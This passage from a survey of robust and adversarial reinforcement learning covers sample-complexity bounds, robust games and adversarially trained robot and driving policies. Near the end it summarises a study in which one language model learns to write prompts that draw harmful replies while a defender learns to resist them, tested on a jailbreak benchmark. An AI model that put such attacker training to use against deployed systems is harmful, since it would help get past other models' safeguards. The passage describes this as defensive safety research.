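Before November 2026, the best upper bound for KL sets was of order 1/(q(1 − γ)⁴ε²) for every δ. For q = 0.01, this is 100 million samples, against 7.9 million under the new bound. The old bound also did not shrink to the bound for ordinary learning as δ went to 0, although a robust problem with a tiny uncertainty set is almost an ordinary problem. Wang and colleagues prove that once δ is below both (1 − γ)² and q, robust learning needs no more samples than ordinary learning, up to constants and logarithms.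 With γ = 0.9 and q = 0.01, this requires δ below 0.01.

At the other extreme, the problem changes character. Giving all the probability to a next state that has nominal probability q uses up a divergence of log(1/q), which is 2.3 for q = 0.1 and 4.6 for q = 0.01. If δ is at least this large, the adversary can make any possible transition certain. The robust Bellman equation becomes

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{s'\,:\,\hat p(s'\mid s,a)>0}\;\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

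where Q(s,a) is the best worst-case return after taking action a in state s. The learner now maximises its return along the worst possible path. It only has to know which next states can occur, not how often they do, and seeing each of them once takes on the order of 1/q samples per pair. For q = 0.01 that is 100 samples, whatever the value of ε. Just below the threshold, Wang and colleagues' upper bound is about 110 million, because there the exact probabilities still matter. The cheap problem is seldom the one a designer wants to solve, since its solution treats a 1% chance of a fall as a certainty.

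Between these extremes, the upper and lower bounds do not always match. At δ = 0.5 and q = 0.01, they differ by a factor of about ten.

### State-rectangular sets and average reward

Li, Wang and Si (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study s-rectangular sets in which the divergences of the rows for all actions in a state may add up to at most δ times the number of actions. Their upper bound is again of order 1/(q(1 − γ)⁴ε²) per state-action pair, or 10 million samples for q = 0.1 and 100 million for q = 0.01 at the values above. The abstract leaves out the factor 1/q.

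The new bound grows more slowly with the number of states and actions than earlier ones. The previous bound for these sets grew with the square of the number of state-action pairs, so for 100 states and 10 actions the new bound is lower by a factor of at least 1,000. There are finitely many deterministic policies, but the best policy may have to randomise, and randomised policies form a continuum. Earlier proofs covered this continuum with a fine grid, whose size inflated the bound. Li, Wang and Si instead track how sensitive the worst-case value is to errors in the kernel.

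The motivating example for these sets is a shop that orders stock before it knows the demand, where an adversary that sees the order is too strong. The sets analysed fit this example only loosely, because a shared budget doesn't require demand to be the same after a large order as after a small one. A shared budget also permits everything that a separate limit of δ on each action permits, and more, so at equal δ it can't give a higher guarantee.

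All of these results discount future rewards. The designer of a warehouse robot that runs indefinitely may instead care about the average reward per step, which has no 1/(1 − γ) to measure the horizon. In *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Chen and Si (2026) use the span, which is how much more total reward the learner can expect over the long run from the best starting state than from the worst. For either kind of rectangularity, they need on the order of span²/(q²ε²) samples per pair to learn a policy, where ε is now an error in reward per step. With a span of 10, q = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, that is a million. Estimating the best achievable average without finding a policy takes a tenth as many.

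Earlier bounds of this kind assumed that the system mixes well under every policy, or something close to it. Lu, Chen and Si assume only that some policy leads from any state to any other, apart from states that the system eventually leaves for good. For total variation, they do not need this condition on the nominal kernel, because an adversary with any δ above 0 can move the system between states.

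### Learning from a fixed dataset

A fixed dataset need not cover all state-action pairs equally. If every pair makes up at least a share μ of the data, Shi and colleagues' bounds still hold with 1/μ in place of the number of pairs. With total variation, 1,000 equally common pairs still require 20 million transitions. If the rarest pair makes up only one transition in a million, the requirement rises to 20 billion, because the dataset must contain enough samples of that pair.

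A learner doesn't need data on every state-action pair if some actions are plainly bad. Under weaker conditions, the data need only cover the pairs that a good robust policy would encounter. This coverage must extend to the worst system as well as the nominal one, since a state that the recorded policy rarely saw may be common once the adversary has acted. For example, data from a robot's successful walks contain little about how to get up after a push knocks it over.

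### States that the nominal system never shows

For robust problems, live interaction may not be enough, even though it lets the learner choose its own actions instead of relying on a fixed dataset. Lu, Zhong and colleagues prove this with an example that has two states, two actions and three steps. The learner starts in a good state, earns 1 for every step that begins there, and never leaves it in the nominal system. In the bad state, which earns nothing, one action is more likely than the other to lead back to the good state, but the learner doesn't know which.

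Let δ = 0.1 under total variation, and suppose that in the bad state, the better action returns to the good state with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.2. The adversary moves a probability of 0.1 from the good state to the bad one, so the choice of action in the bad state affects the worst-case return, which is 2.79 with the better action and 2.72 with the other. But the nominal system never visits the bad state, so no number of episodes sampled from that system can show which action is better.

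Researchers often measure live learning by regret, the total shortfall in worst-case return over all episodes. In an ordinary MDP, the regret of good methods grows as the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall goes to 0. Here there are two possible systems, one for each way of assigning the actions. In at least one of them, any learner loses 0.035 per episode on average, so its regret grows linearly. A learner with a generative model could identify the system with a few dozen queries in the bad state.

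Making the bad state reachable does not help much. If the nominal system enters it with probability 2⁻³⁰ at each step, the learner will wait about a billion steps on average for a single visit.

The obstacle disappears if the worst state has value zero whatever the learner does there. An adversary with a total-variation budget will then shift probability to that state, where there is nothing to learn. Lu and colleagues show that the worst-case expected value of the next state equals 1 − δ times the lowest expected value over kernels that raise no nominal probability by a factor of more than 1/(1 − δ). These kernels can't reach a state that the nominal kernel never reaches. The assumption fits a robot that breaks when it falls, but it may not fit one that can get up again.

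Under this assumption, Lu and colleagues' algorithm plans with optimistic estimates, which favour actions it has seldom tried. For episodes of H steps, it needs on the order of min(H, 1/δ)H²/ε² episodes per state-action pair. With H = 10, δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, this is 20,000, the same figure as with a generative model, though each episode now contains ten transitions. Lu and colleagues apply the result to a shop that must place an emergency order when its backlog gets too large. For a shop with room for 50 items, a backlog limit of 10 and orders of up to 20, the bound is about 24 million episodes, which is feasible only in simulation.

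Adding a worthless, unreachable state to an ordinary MDP doesn't change the best policy. In a robust MDP, the adversary could send the learner to that state, so adding it would satisfy the assumption but would lower the guarantee and might change the best policy.

KL and chi-squared adversaries can't create transitions that the nominal kernel lacks, but they can make rare ones much more likely. At δ = 0.5, a KL adversary can raise the probability of a transition from 1% to 22%. The probability of reaching a state three such transitions away then rises from one in a million to about 1%.

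He and colleagues measure difficulty by this factor. Their "supremal visitation ratio" is the largest ratio, over all policies, steps and states, of the chance of being in a state in the worst system to the chance in the nominal one. For total variation, KL and chi-squared sets, their algorithm's regret grows with the square root of the product of this ratio and the number of episodes, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid that dependence. They also construct problems in which the ratio is 2²ᴬ for A actions, or about a million for ten actions. Dong and coauthors had earlier claimed a good regret bound for total variation without any such condition, but Lu and colleagues found errors in the proof, as did He and colleagues.

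He and colleagues also tested learned policies on a five-state problem, perturbing its transitions by increasing amounts. The ordinary policy's return fell steeply, but the robust policies did not all outperform it until the perturbation exceeded 0.6.

*ORVIT* (2025) gives bounds for live learning with chi-squared and KL sets that need no assumption about worthless states or visitation ratios. The KL bound contains a factor of exp(2H²), which is about 10⁸⁷ for ten steps, so it doesn't make the problem tractable. The chi-squared bound has no exponential factor and grows as H⁵(1 + δ)/ε² per state-action pair. This seems to conflict with He and colleagues' theorem, which also covers chi-squared sets. The two results can both hold only if δ, the number of states or the number of steps becomes exponentially large in the hard problems.

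### Several learners in an uncertain system

Robustness can also matter when several players learn at once. Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, give an example with a fisherman and an enforcement agency, where the state is the number of punishments the fisherman has received. Changing one model parameter from 0.049 to 0.051 shifts the equilibrium from one in which the fisherman loses the licence to one with no punishments. In a robust version of the game, each player maximises its own worst-case return over its own uncertainty set, and the equilibrium is the same for both values.

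With a generative model and total-variation uncertainty sets, their algorithm finds such an equilibrium using a number of samples that grows with the product of the players' numbers of actions. Their lower bound grows only with the largest number of actions any player has. For five players with ten actions each, the product is 100,000 and the largest number is 10.

In *Sample-Efficient Tabular Self-Play for Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) study two players with opposed rewards who learn from a fixed dataset. Their sample bound grows with the sum of the players' action counts instead of the product, so for ten actions each the factor falls from 100 to 20. They also prove a lower bound that grows with the sum, and they extend the algorithm to more players. With five players, the factor would be 50. The dataset must cover the states that arise when one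 player follows its equilibrium policy and the other deviates, in the worst systems as well as the nominal one. The robust game is no longer strictly zero-sum, because each player guards against its own worst kernel. The two kernels can differ, so one player's worst-case gain need not equal the other's worst-case loss.

### Followers whose responses must be learned

The adversary in a robust MDP has a known aim and known limits, so the learner can compute the adversary's response. Other followers, such as a person in a corridor or a rival firm, have their own aims. A leader that doesn't know those aims must learn how the follower will respond to each commitment, and in that case more data may not reduce the error.

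Suppose a robot can commit to driving slowly or fast near a person. Driving slowly earns it 0.5 whatever the person does, while driving fast earns it 1 if the person waits and 0 if the person steps out. If the robot drives slowly, the person is indifferent between waiting and stepping out. If it drives fast, waiting is worth 0.501 to the person and stepping out is worth 0.500, so the person waits and the robot should drive fast. If those two values were swapped, the person would step out, so the robot should drive slowly.

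A robot that sees only noisy samples of these payoffs needs about a million of them to tell 0.501 from 0.500, ignoring constants. With a difference of 0.0001 it would need 100 million. For any number of samples there is a difference too small to detect, and the wrong choice still lowers the robot's payoff by 0.5. The two options are nearly equal in value for the follower but not for the leader, so confusing them does more harm than in most learning problems, where options that are hard to tell apart are also nearly equal in value.

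*Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2021) defines this loss as the gap between the leader's best guarantee when the follower best-responds exactly and its best guarantee when the follower may choose any response within ε of its best. In the example, the first guarantee is 1 and the second is 0.5 for any ε of at least 0.001. The paper proves that no algorithm can close the gap in general from finitely many noisy samples, and it gives algorithms that come within ε of the second guarantee.

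In a zero-sum game the gap is 0, because the follower's best response minimizes the leader's return and any other response leaves the leader at least as well off. The only remaining error comes from estimating the returns, and if each estimate is within ε of the true return, the estimated minimum is within ε of the true minimum. A similar bound holds when the game is nearly zero-sum. If the follower's payoff is −J plus a private term between −c and c, replacing its best response with any other lowers the leader's return by at most 2c. The person in the corridor is a different case, because that person's payoff hardly depends on whether the robot's return is 0 or 1.

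A leader that can vary its commitment smoothly may be able to avoid a near-tie. In Garrido-Merchán's game, the leader plays top with probability p and gets 3 + p if the follower plays right. The follower prefers right by 1 − 2p. If the estimate of that preference may be off by 0.1, the leader can choose p just below 0.45, which keeps the preference larger than the error. The leader then gets almost 3.45 instead of almost 3.5. In the corridor, mixing slow and fast does not help, because every mixture that includes some fast driving has the same near-tie.

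The number of samples needed also depends on what the leader observes. If the person always makes the best choice, observing once what they do when the robot drives fast is enough to show which response is best for them, however small the difference in payoffs. This doesn't work if the person is still learning, because someone who can't yet tell a payoff of 0.501 from one of 0.500 may choose either.

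When the follower is an opponent, the leader can do without a model of it. The July 2026 revision of Lu and colleagues' paper includes a game in which both the opponent's behaviour and the transition probabilities are uncertain, and in which the opponent may change its policy from episode to episode. The learner estimates only the transitions that follow each pair of actions. It then plays the policy with the best guarantee against every opponent and every kernel in the uncertainty set. If the worst state is worth nothing, its regret relative to that guarantee is at most of order

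$$\min(H,1/\delta)\,H\,S\,\sqrt{A\,B\,K},$$

where S is the number of states, A and B are the players' numbers of actions and K is the number of episodes. For 20 states, five actions each, ten steps and δ = 0.5, the bound on the average shortfall drops below 1 after about 4 million episodes, again ignoring constants.

This guarantee holds however the opponent learns, but it is only a lower bound. If the opponent is careless or has other aims, a leader that predicted its responses could get more than the worst-case value, but would again have to handle near-ties.

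## Neural policies trained against a learned adversary

Most of the guarantees so far apply to tabular problems or linear systems. For a neural policy that controls a simulated robot, researchers usually train a second network as the adversary and then test the policy's robustness experimentally. These experiments measure performance only under the disturbances tested, and the policy's worst-case performance can be much lower.

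### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) applied Morimoto and Doya's idea of a learned disturber to deep networks. Its method, RARL, is a zero-sum game between two networks, a learner and an adversary, which both observe the state at every time step and act simultaneously. The learner sets the forces or torques that drive the robot, and the adversary applies forces to parts of the robot's body that the designer has chosen.

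RARL trains the learner for some number of updates against a frozen adversary, then trains the adversary against the frozen learner, and repeats. Neither phase has to reach a full best response, so RARL resembles alternating GDA more than the nested methods for linear systems. Zhang, Hu and Başar later found that this scheme could destabilise even a linear system. Both players used the same policy-gradient algorithm and networks with two hidden layers of 64 units.

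Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per robot from different random starting points. The returns below are for the best policy from each method, tested without disturbances.

| Simulated robot | Where the adversary pushes | Numbers it sets per step | Standard training | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | Centre of the pole | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | Torso and both feet | 6 | 5,093 | 5,444 |
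| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 3 | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper (one leg) | Foot | 2 | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | Both feet | 4 | 5,418 | 5,854 |

RARL's best policy was 7–8% better on two robots and about equal on the other three. Averaged over all 50 runs, RARL did better on every robot except the pole, where the methods tied, so part of the benefit was that fewer training runs went badly.

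"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) tests robustness by freezing the policies and changing the robot's mass, its friction or both. The standard policies lost much of their return when the friction differed from training, and the RARL policies lost less. When a new adversary was trained against each frozen policy, the RARL policies again did better. That adversary was of the same kind as the one in training, so this test gives little evidence of how the policies handle pushes elsewhere on the body.

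The learned attacks make physical sense. When the cart is moving fast and the pole is upright, the adversary pushes the pole in the direction of travel. The cart then has to speed up to stay under the pole, and may run out of track. A push the other way would do less harm, because the cart could recover by slowing down. The designer has to choose how hard the adversary may push, since a strong enough adversary makes any task impossible. Huang and colleagues instead regulate the adversary so that the task gets harder as the learner improves.

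### Adversaries that change the action

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019), Tessler, Efroni and Mannor have the adversary interfere with the learner's own action instead of applying hand-picked forces. In one version, the adversary takes over with probability α and plays its own action ā instead of the learner's action a, which they compare to a sudden shove. In the other, the robot always carries out the mixture (1 − α)a + αā, which they compare to a steady force, such as extra weight.

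The two games look alike but have different solutions. Let q(c) be the value of carrying out action c in the current state, with later play held fixed. The expected values are

$$(1-\alpha)\,q(a)+\alpha\,q(\bar a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad q\big((1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a\big).$$

In the takeover game, neither player's best choice depends on the other's, so the order of moves doesn't matter and a deterministic policy is enough, whereas in the mixing game the choices interact. Suppose actions lie between −1 and 1, q(c) = c² and α = 1/2. In the takeover game, the learner plays 1, the adversary plays 0, and the value is 1/2. In the mixing game, the adversary can answer any fixed action a with −a, making the value 0, but the learner can guarantee an expected value of 1/4 by choosing −1 or 1 with equal probability. The mixing game is the line game of the two points in another form.

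Tessler and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to the equilibrium of the takeover game for finite problems with exact computation. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) gives an algorithm for the same game whose sample complexity is of the best possible order. Neither result covers neural networks, and the networks in the 2019 experiments were deterministic, so they could not represent the randomized policies that the mixing game may require.

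In those experiments, both versions beat standard training on most of the simulated robots, often even with no disturbance. But the disturbances were random actions and changed masses, so the experiments tested varied conditions, not a worst case. On the pole-balancing task, the takeover version did worse than standard training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that an adversary in control 10% of the time may be too strong for such a task, or that settings tuned on Hopper did not transfer.

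According to the theory of GDA, stability near a solution may require the adversary to learn faster than the learner. In the takeover game, however, Tessler and colleagues gave the learner ten updates for each adversary update, and the policies got worse when they favoured the adversary instead. This doesn't refute the theory, because they kept the total number of updates the same, so favouring the adversary left the learner with far fewer.

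### Adversaries that distort the observation

A faulty or hacked sensor changes the policy's observation of the robot's state but not the state itself. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, model this with an adversary that can replace the observation of the true state s with any reading in a permitted set B(s), usually a small box around s.

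Against a fixed policy without memory, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are the false readings. The learner's problem is harder because one reading can come from several true states, and the policy must respond to all of them in the same way. A change that raises the return from one state may lower it from another, so there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every state. Randomising can help. In a three-state example, the adversary reduces the ordinary optimal policy's return to zero by showing it the wrong states, but a policy that acts at random is unaffected because it ignores the reading.

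Zhang and colleagues also bound the damage. If no permitted false reading changes the policy's action probabilities by more than D in total variation, the adversary can lower the return by at most

$$2\Big(1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)R_{\max}\,D,$$

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. At γ = 0.99 the factor in front of R_max is about 19,800. With rewards between 0 and 1 the return can't exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when D is below about 0.005. Its practical use was to suggest a penalty, added during training, on how much the action changes when the reading changes slightly.

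The penalty worked well in tests. On Humanoid, a simulated body with 376 state variables, the strongest of five attacks cut a standard policy's return from 5,271 to 884. With the penalty, the return fell only from 6,624 to 6,074. Training on attacked observations alone did not work. A Humanoid policy trained under attack for half of its steps had a return of 234 even without an attack.

*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) treats the same problem as a Stackelberg game in which only the follower sees the true state. Since an exact equilibrium may not exist, the paper aims for an approximate one. Given a reading, the learner considers every state that could have produced it and picks the action with the highest worst-case value across those states.

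Memory shortens the list of possible states. Suppose a robot in a corridor has a position sensor that may be wrong by up to 1 metre. A reading of 5 means the robot is between 4 and 6. It moves forward exactly 1 metre, so it must now be between 5 and 7. If the next reading is 7.5, the sensor alone would allow 6.5 to 8.5, but combining the two ranges leaves only 6.5 to 7. In larger problems, Sun and Zheng approximate this calculation with a recurrent network. For video games, they use a diffusion model, which removes noise from images, to produce plausible versions of the true screen.

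In a small navigation task with large perturbations, Sun and Zheng's policy earned 177 against a learned attacker, while a standard policy earned −36 and one trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty earned −68. In the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, their policy scored 19.3 under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 6% of its range, while the penalised policy scored −20. The method slightly lowers the score without attacks, from 21 to 19.9, and its diffusion model slows every decision. Sun and Zheng leave open how to build an attacker that manipulates the learner's beliefs. Until such an attacker is tested, the results may overstate the method's robustness, because they come from attackers designed for other defences.

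### A world model as the adversary

In offline training, where the learner has only a fixed dataset, it can fit a model of the environment and practise inside that model, but it then tends to exploit the model's errors in situations the data hardly cover. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, turn the model itself into the adversary. With p̂ the model that best fits the dataset 𝒟, the adversary may choose any model p that satisfies

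$$\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(p(\cdot\mid s,a),\hat p(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)^2\Big]\le\xi .$$

Because this is an average over the data, it constrains the adversary more tightly in common situations than in rare ones. If ξ = 0.01, the adversary can move at most 14% of the probability for a state-action pair that makes up half the data, even if it uses its whole allowance there. It can move all of the probability for a pair that makes up 1% of the data. This encourages the learner to stay near what the dataset covers.

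The allowance is shared among all states, so the uncertainty set is not rectangular and the robust Bellman equation doesn't solve the problem. Rigter and colleagues instead alternate gradient steps on the policy and the model. The model's step resembles a policy gradient, with the next state and reward in place of an action. It raises the probability of outcomes that are worse than the learner's estimate, while a second term keeps the model close to the data.

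If the true environment lies in the set, which the theory ensures with high probability, a policy's worst value over the set is a lower bound on its true return. A model trained by gradient steps may not reach that minimum, and the value it gives can then exceed the true return. On D4RL, a standard collection of offline tasks, Rigter and colleagues report better results than earlier methods and found the adversarial updates crucial to those results.

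### Why the policy needs a fresh adversary

For every method in this section, a test against one adversary gives only an upper bound on the worst-case return, and a better search can only lower that bound. The adversary left over from training is often weak. It may have had too few updates, become stuck in a local minimum, or adapted to an earlier version of the learner. A high return at the end of training can therefore mean either a robust policy or a weak adversary. The obvious check is to freeze the policy and train a new adversary against it from scratch.

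Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained policies against a learned adversary that distorts their observations. The adversary treats the policy as part of the environment and learns from the rewards alone, so it needs no access to the policy's network. The table compares it with random noise and with the most damaging of the five other attacks they ran, all under the same limit on perturbation size.

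| Policy | No attack | Random noise | Best other attack | Newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, standard | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 |
| Ant, penalised | 4,292 | 4,986 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah, standard | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 |
| HalfCheetah, penalised | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,283 | 3,028 |
| Walker2d, penalised | 4,487 | 4,867 | 3,668 | 2,908 |

Random noise is almost useless as a test of worst-case robustness here. The standard policy for Ant, a four-legged robot, loses only 7% of its return under noise but walks backwards under the trained adversary. The penalised policies are more robust, but on Ant and Walker2d, estimates from earlier attacks overstated their worst-case returns by at least a quarter. The 2020 Humanoid result of 6,074 is likewise only an upper bound on the worst-case return, and the later tests covered four robots but not Humanoid.

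Zhang and colleagues then used the stronger adversary for training, alternating its updates with the learner's. They evaluated each policy by attacking it with hundreds of adversaries and keeping the lowest return, and they reported the median policy from 21 training runs. On Ant, alternating training alone gave a worst return of 33. Adding memory raised it to 716, and adding the smoothness penalty as well raised it to 3,765. On HalfCheetah, the full combination scored 4,806 under the strongest attack and 6,157 without attacks, both well above the penalised policy's scores.

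Memory helps because a learner that faces a fixed observation adversary no longer sees the true state and has to infer it. In a small grid world solved without a neural network, an adversary that shifted the reported position by one cell repeatedly sent the ordinary optimal policy into a trap. A controller with eight memory states avoided almost all the damage.

Testing a policy against even hundreds of adversaries gives only an upper bound on its worst-case return. A lower bound requires a proof. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues showed how to prove that an attack cannot change a single decision in a video game, by bounding the network's output over all the observations the attacker is allowed to produce. If every action in an episode passes this check, no permitted attack could have changed that episode. The check does not cover other episodes, and it may fail to certify a safe action if the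 bounds are loose.

### Several adversaries, or random variation

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, ran a RARL-like procedure from several random starting points, using an adversary that adds to the learner's action, and then swapped the adversaries between runs. Each policy did well against its own adversary but very badly against those from other runs. This is an easier test than a new adversary trained against the policy, because the swapped adversaries had learned to beat a different policy.

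Vinitsky and colleagues explain why training against a single adversary can fail with the example of a robot walking east in a side wind. If the adversary's wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north. It is then unprepared for wind from the south and may topple when the wind stops. One adversary is enough to find the worst case for a finished policy, but during training the learner can cancel whatever that adversary does. They therefore train three or five adversaries at once and draw one at random for each episode. Policies trained against three held up well when the adversaries were swapped.

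The usual alternative is domain randomisation, which trains the policy under randomly varied conditions, here different masses and friction levels. It has no adversary and maximises average return across those conditions. The table gives mean returns over ten training runs on eight test conditions that applied different friction levels to different parts of the body.

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random variation |
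|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against several adversaries clearly beat training against one on Hopper and HalfCheetah, while on Ant the number hardly mattered. Random variation was best on two of the three robots. It had an advantage because the designer had chosen to vary the quantities that would change in testing, whereas the adversaries could only interfere with actions. It did poorly on HalfCheetah because friction in training ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 of normal, and the learner did well on slippery ground at the expense of other conditions. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the range to 0.5–1.5, random variation gave the most robust policy on HalfCheetah as well.

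A designer who knows what will vary, and roughly by how much, may not need an adversary. The case for one is stronger when the designer is less sure of these things. Vinitsky and colleagues don't know why using several adversaries helps. Together, the adversaries may approximate a randomised opponent, or having more of them may just make it likelier that one is strong. On Hopper, test returns peaked at about three adversaries, perhaps because each gets less training as the number grows.

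### Driving among learned attackers

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) applies the game to traffic. A simulator replays recorded scenes, and the adversary controls another vehicle. The method, ADV-0, starts with a network that generates plausible paths for that vehicle. A quick geometric calculation uses the driving policy's own recent trajectories to estimate its return against each path. The adversary favours paths with low estimates. ADV-0 then trains the network on pairs of paths, making the more damaging path in each pair more likely while keeping the network's paths close to ordinary traffic. The adversary targets the driving policy's whole return, so it also finds ways to make the car stall or leave its route without a crash.

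The experiments covered six reinforcement learning algorithms with five training runs each. The table entries are crash rates, and CAT and SAGE are earlier methods of generating dangerous traffic.

| Training traffic | Recorded | Heuristic attacker | SAGE | CAT | ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 20.9% | 31.0% | 33.9% | 36.8% | 37.4% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 26.1% | 30.7% | 31.3% | 33.2% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 21.7% | 26.3% | 27.1% | 28.9% |

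ADV-0's policy did better under CAT's attacks than the policies trained on them, which is good evidence that it had not merely memorised its own adversary. The improvement carried over to recorded scenes chosen for being dangerous or unusual. When traffic reacted to the car, the policy had near misses in 63% of those scenes, compared with 83% for policies trained with CAT and 90% for those trained on recorded traffic. These relative gains are large, but the policy still crashes in more than a quarter of attacked scenes, which is far from safe.

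The study also measured how good the attacker's search was. The driver's return was 29.9 when the attacker chose paths by the quick estimate, and 27.6 when it simulated every candidate and chose the worst. The true worst case must be lower still, because both searches considered only the paths the network had proposed.

A temperature parameter controls how strongly the attacker prefers damaging paths. At a high temperature, the attacker picks paths almost at random, which amounts to domain randomisation. Policies trained this way were less robust than those trained at an intermediate temperature, and so were policies trained against an attacker that always picked the most damaging path.

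The paper proves that the return in real traffic is at least the return against the adversary minus a term that grows with the adversary's divergence from ordinary traffic. At γ = 0.99, that term is about 140 times the largest possible value times the square root of the KL divergence. It exceeds the largest possible value unless the divergence is below about 0.00005, so the support for ADV-0 comes from the crash rates, not the theorem.

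### Language models trained against an attacker

Safety training for language models has often relied on fixed collections of harmful prompts, which a model can learn to refuse while remaining vulnerable to new ones. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), Liu, Jiang and colleagues train one model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker writes prompts meant to draw out a harmful reply, the defender answers them, and a separate model judges the result. The game is zero-sum, and at a Nash equilibrium the defender's reply to every prompt must be safe. The defender can always reply safely, if only by refusing, so the prompts the attacker uses at equilibrium draw no harmful replies. If any other prompt did, the attacker would gain by switching to it, which contradicts the equilibrium.

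The guarantee holds only at the equilibrium, which gradient training may not reach, and "safe" means only that the judge labels a response safe. Liu and colleagues report that their attackers' prompts were about 22% more varied than those of attackers trained against a fixed defender. They also report a 65.5% improvement in robustness on WildJailbreak, a benchmark of adversarial prompts, over defenders trained against a fixed attacker. These results support training the two roles together, but a benchmark is a fixed list of attacks. As with the robots, a stricter test would be to freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it.

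## Limiting the adversary to avoid excessive caution

An adversary that can make every policy perform equally badly gives the learner no basis for choosing among them, so designers limit the adversary's actions or change its objective.

### When every policy fails

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal. In an open environment, policy A earns 10 and policy B earns 0. In a sealed environment, with a wall around the goal, every policy earns 0. Both policies have a worst-case return of 0, so the worst-case criterion ranks them equally, even though A is never worse than B.

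Breaking ties in favour of the policy with the better ordinary return would solve this case, but not one in which the policies' worst cases differ slightly. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) give an example where one policy earns 0 in both of two environments and another earns 100 in one and −1 in the other. The worst-case criterion favours the first policy, which never succeeds, because its lowest return is 0 rather than −1.

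Minimax regret is an alternative that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. A policy's regret under a disturbance d is its shortfall from the best return that any policy could get under d,

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,d)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',d)-J(\pi,d),$$

and the criterion picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In the sealed environment every policy has a regret of 0. In the open one, A has a regret of 0 and B has a regret of 10, so minimax regret prefers A. In Dennis and colleagues' example, the policy that never succeeds has a largest regret of 100, and the other has a largest regret of 1.

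The same problem appears in training. Dennis and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged Hopper against an adversary that applied torques to its joints. They raised the adversary's strength from 10% to 100% of the learner's over 300 iterations, then removed the limit. The learner's reward fell to zero and stayed there. If the return is zero whatever the learner changes, it has no gradient to follow. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a simulated walker. Under an unrestricted adversary, the walker spent much of its training close to the ground, off balance and barely moving, so it got little practice at walking.

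### Choosing what to permit

The simplest way to limit the adversary is with physical limits, such as a motor's maximum torque or the friction of a wet floor. These limits don't cover disturbances that nobody thought to list. They can also be too loose, because setting each limit separately lets the adversary combine the heaviest load with the slipperiest floor and the weakest motor, a combination that may never occur.

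When the designer has data, the set can come from a statistical confidence region. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, describe the standard construction. In terms of total variation, the set for a state-action pair with n observed transitions has size

$$\delta=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\,\log\frac{S\,A\,2^{S}}{f}},$$

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and f is the accepted chance that the true probabilities lie outside the set somewhere. With 100 states, 10 actions, f = 5% and 100 transitions per pair, δ is 0.63, so the adversary can move most of the probability. Reducing δ to 0.1 takes about 4,000 transitions per pair.

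Petrik and Russell argue that these sets are larger than necessary because they protect every policy and every value function at once, while the designer needs a guarantee only for the policy that will be used. If the designer knew how the states rank by value, about 725 transitions per pair would be enough. Petrik and Russell's method builds a set that is safe for a few candidate value functions, solves the robust problem, and enlarges the set only if the solution is not yet safe. Because the method is Bayesian, its guarantee also depends on the designer's prior beliefs.

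A confidence set accounts for sampling error, but its guarantee assumes that the data come from the system in which the policy will run. If the floor is later polished, more data about the old floor only shrinks the set around the wrong probabilities. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, for some policy that is optimal for the estimated system, the worst-case average reward falls short of the best possible by at most a multiple of the set's size. Once the set is small enough, robust planning therefore improves the worst-case average reward very little.

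A third option is to limit how often the adversary may act. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) allow at most D deviations from the estimated system. Suppose a robot takes 100 steps. A fast gait earns 1 per step but 0 on any step with a gust of wind, and a careful gait earns 0.9 per step with or without gusts. If the adversary can send a gust at every step, the fast gait guarantees 0 and the careful gait guarantees 90. If it can send at most eight gusts, the fast gait guarantees 92.

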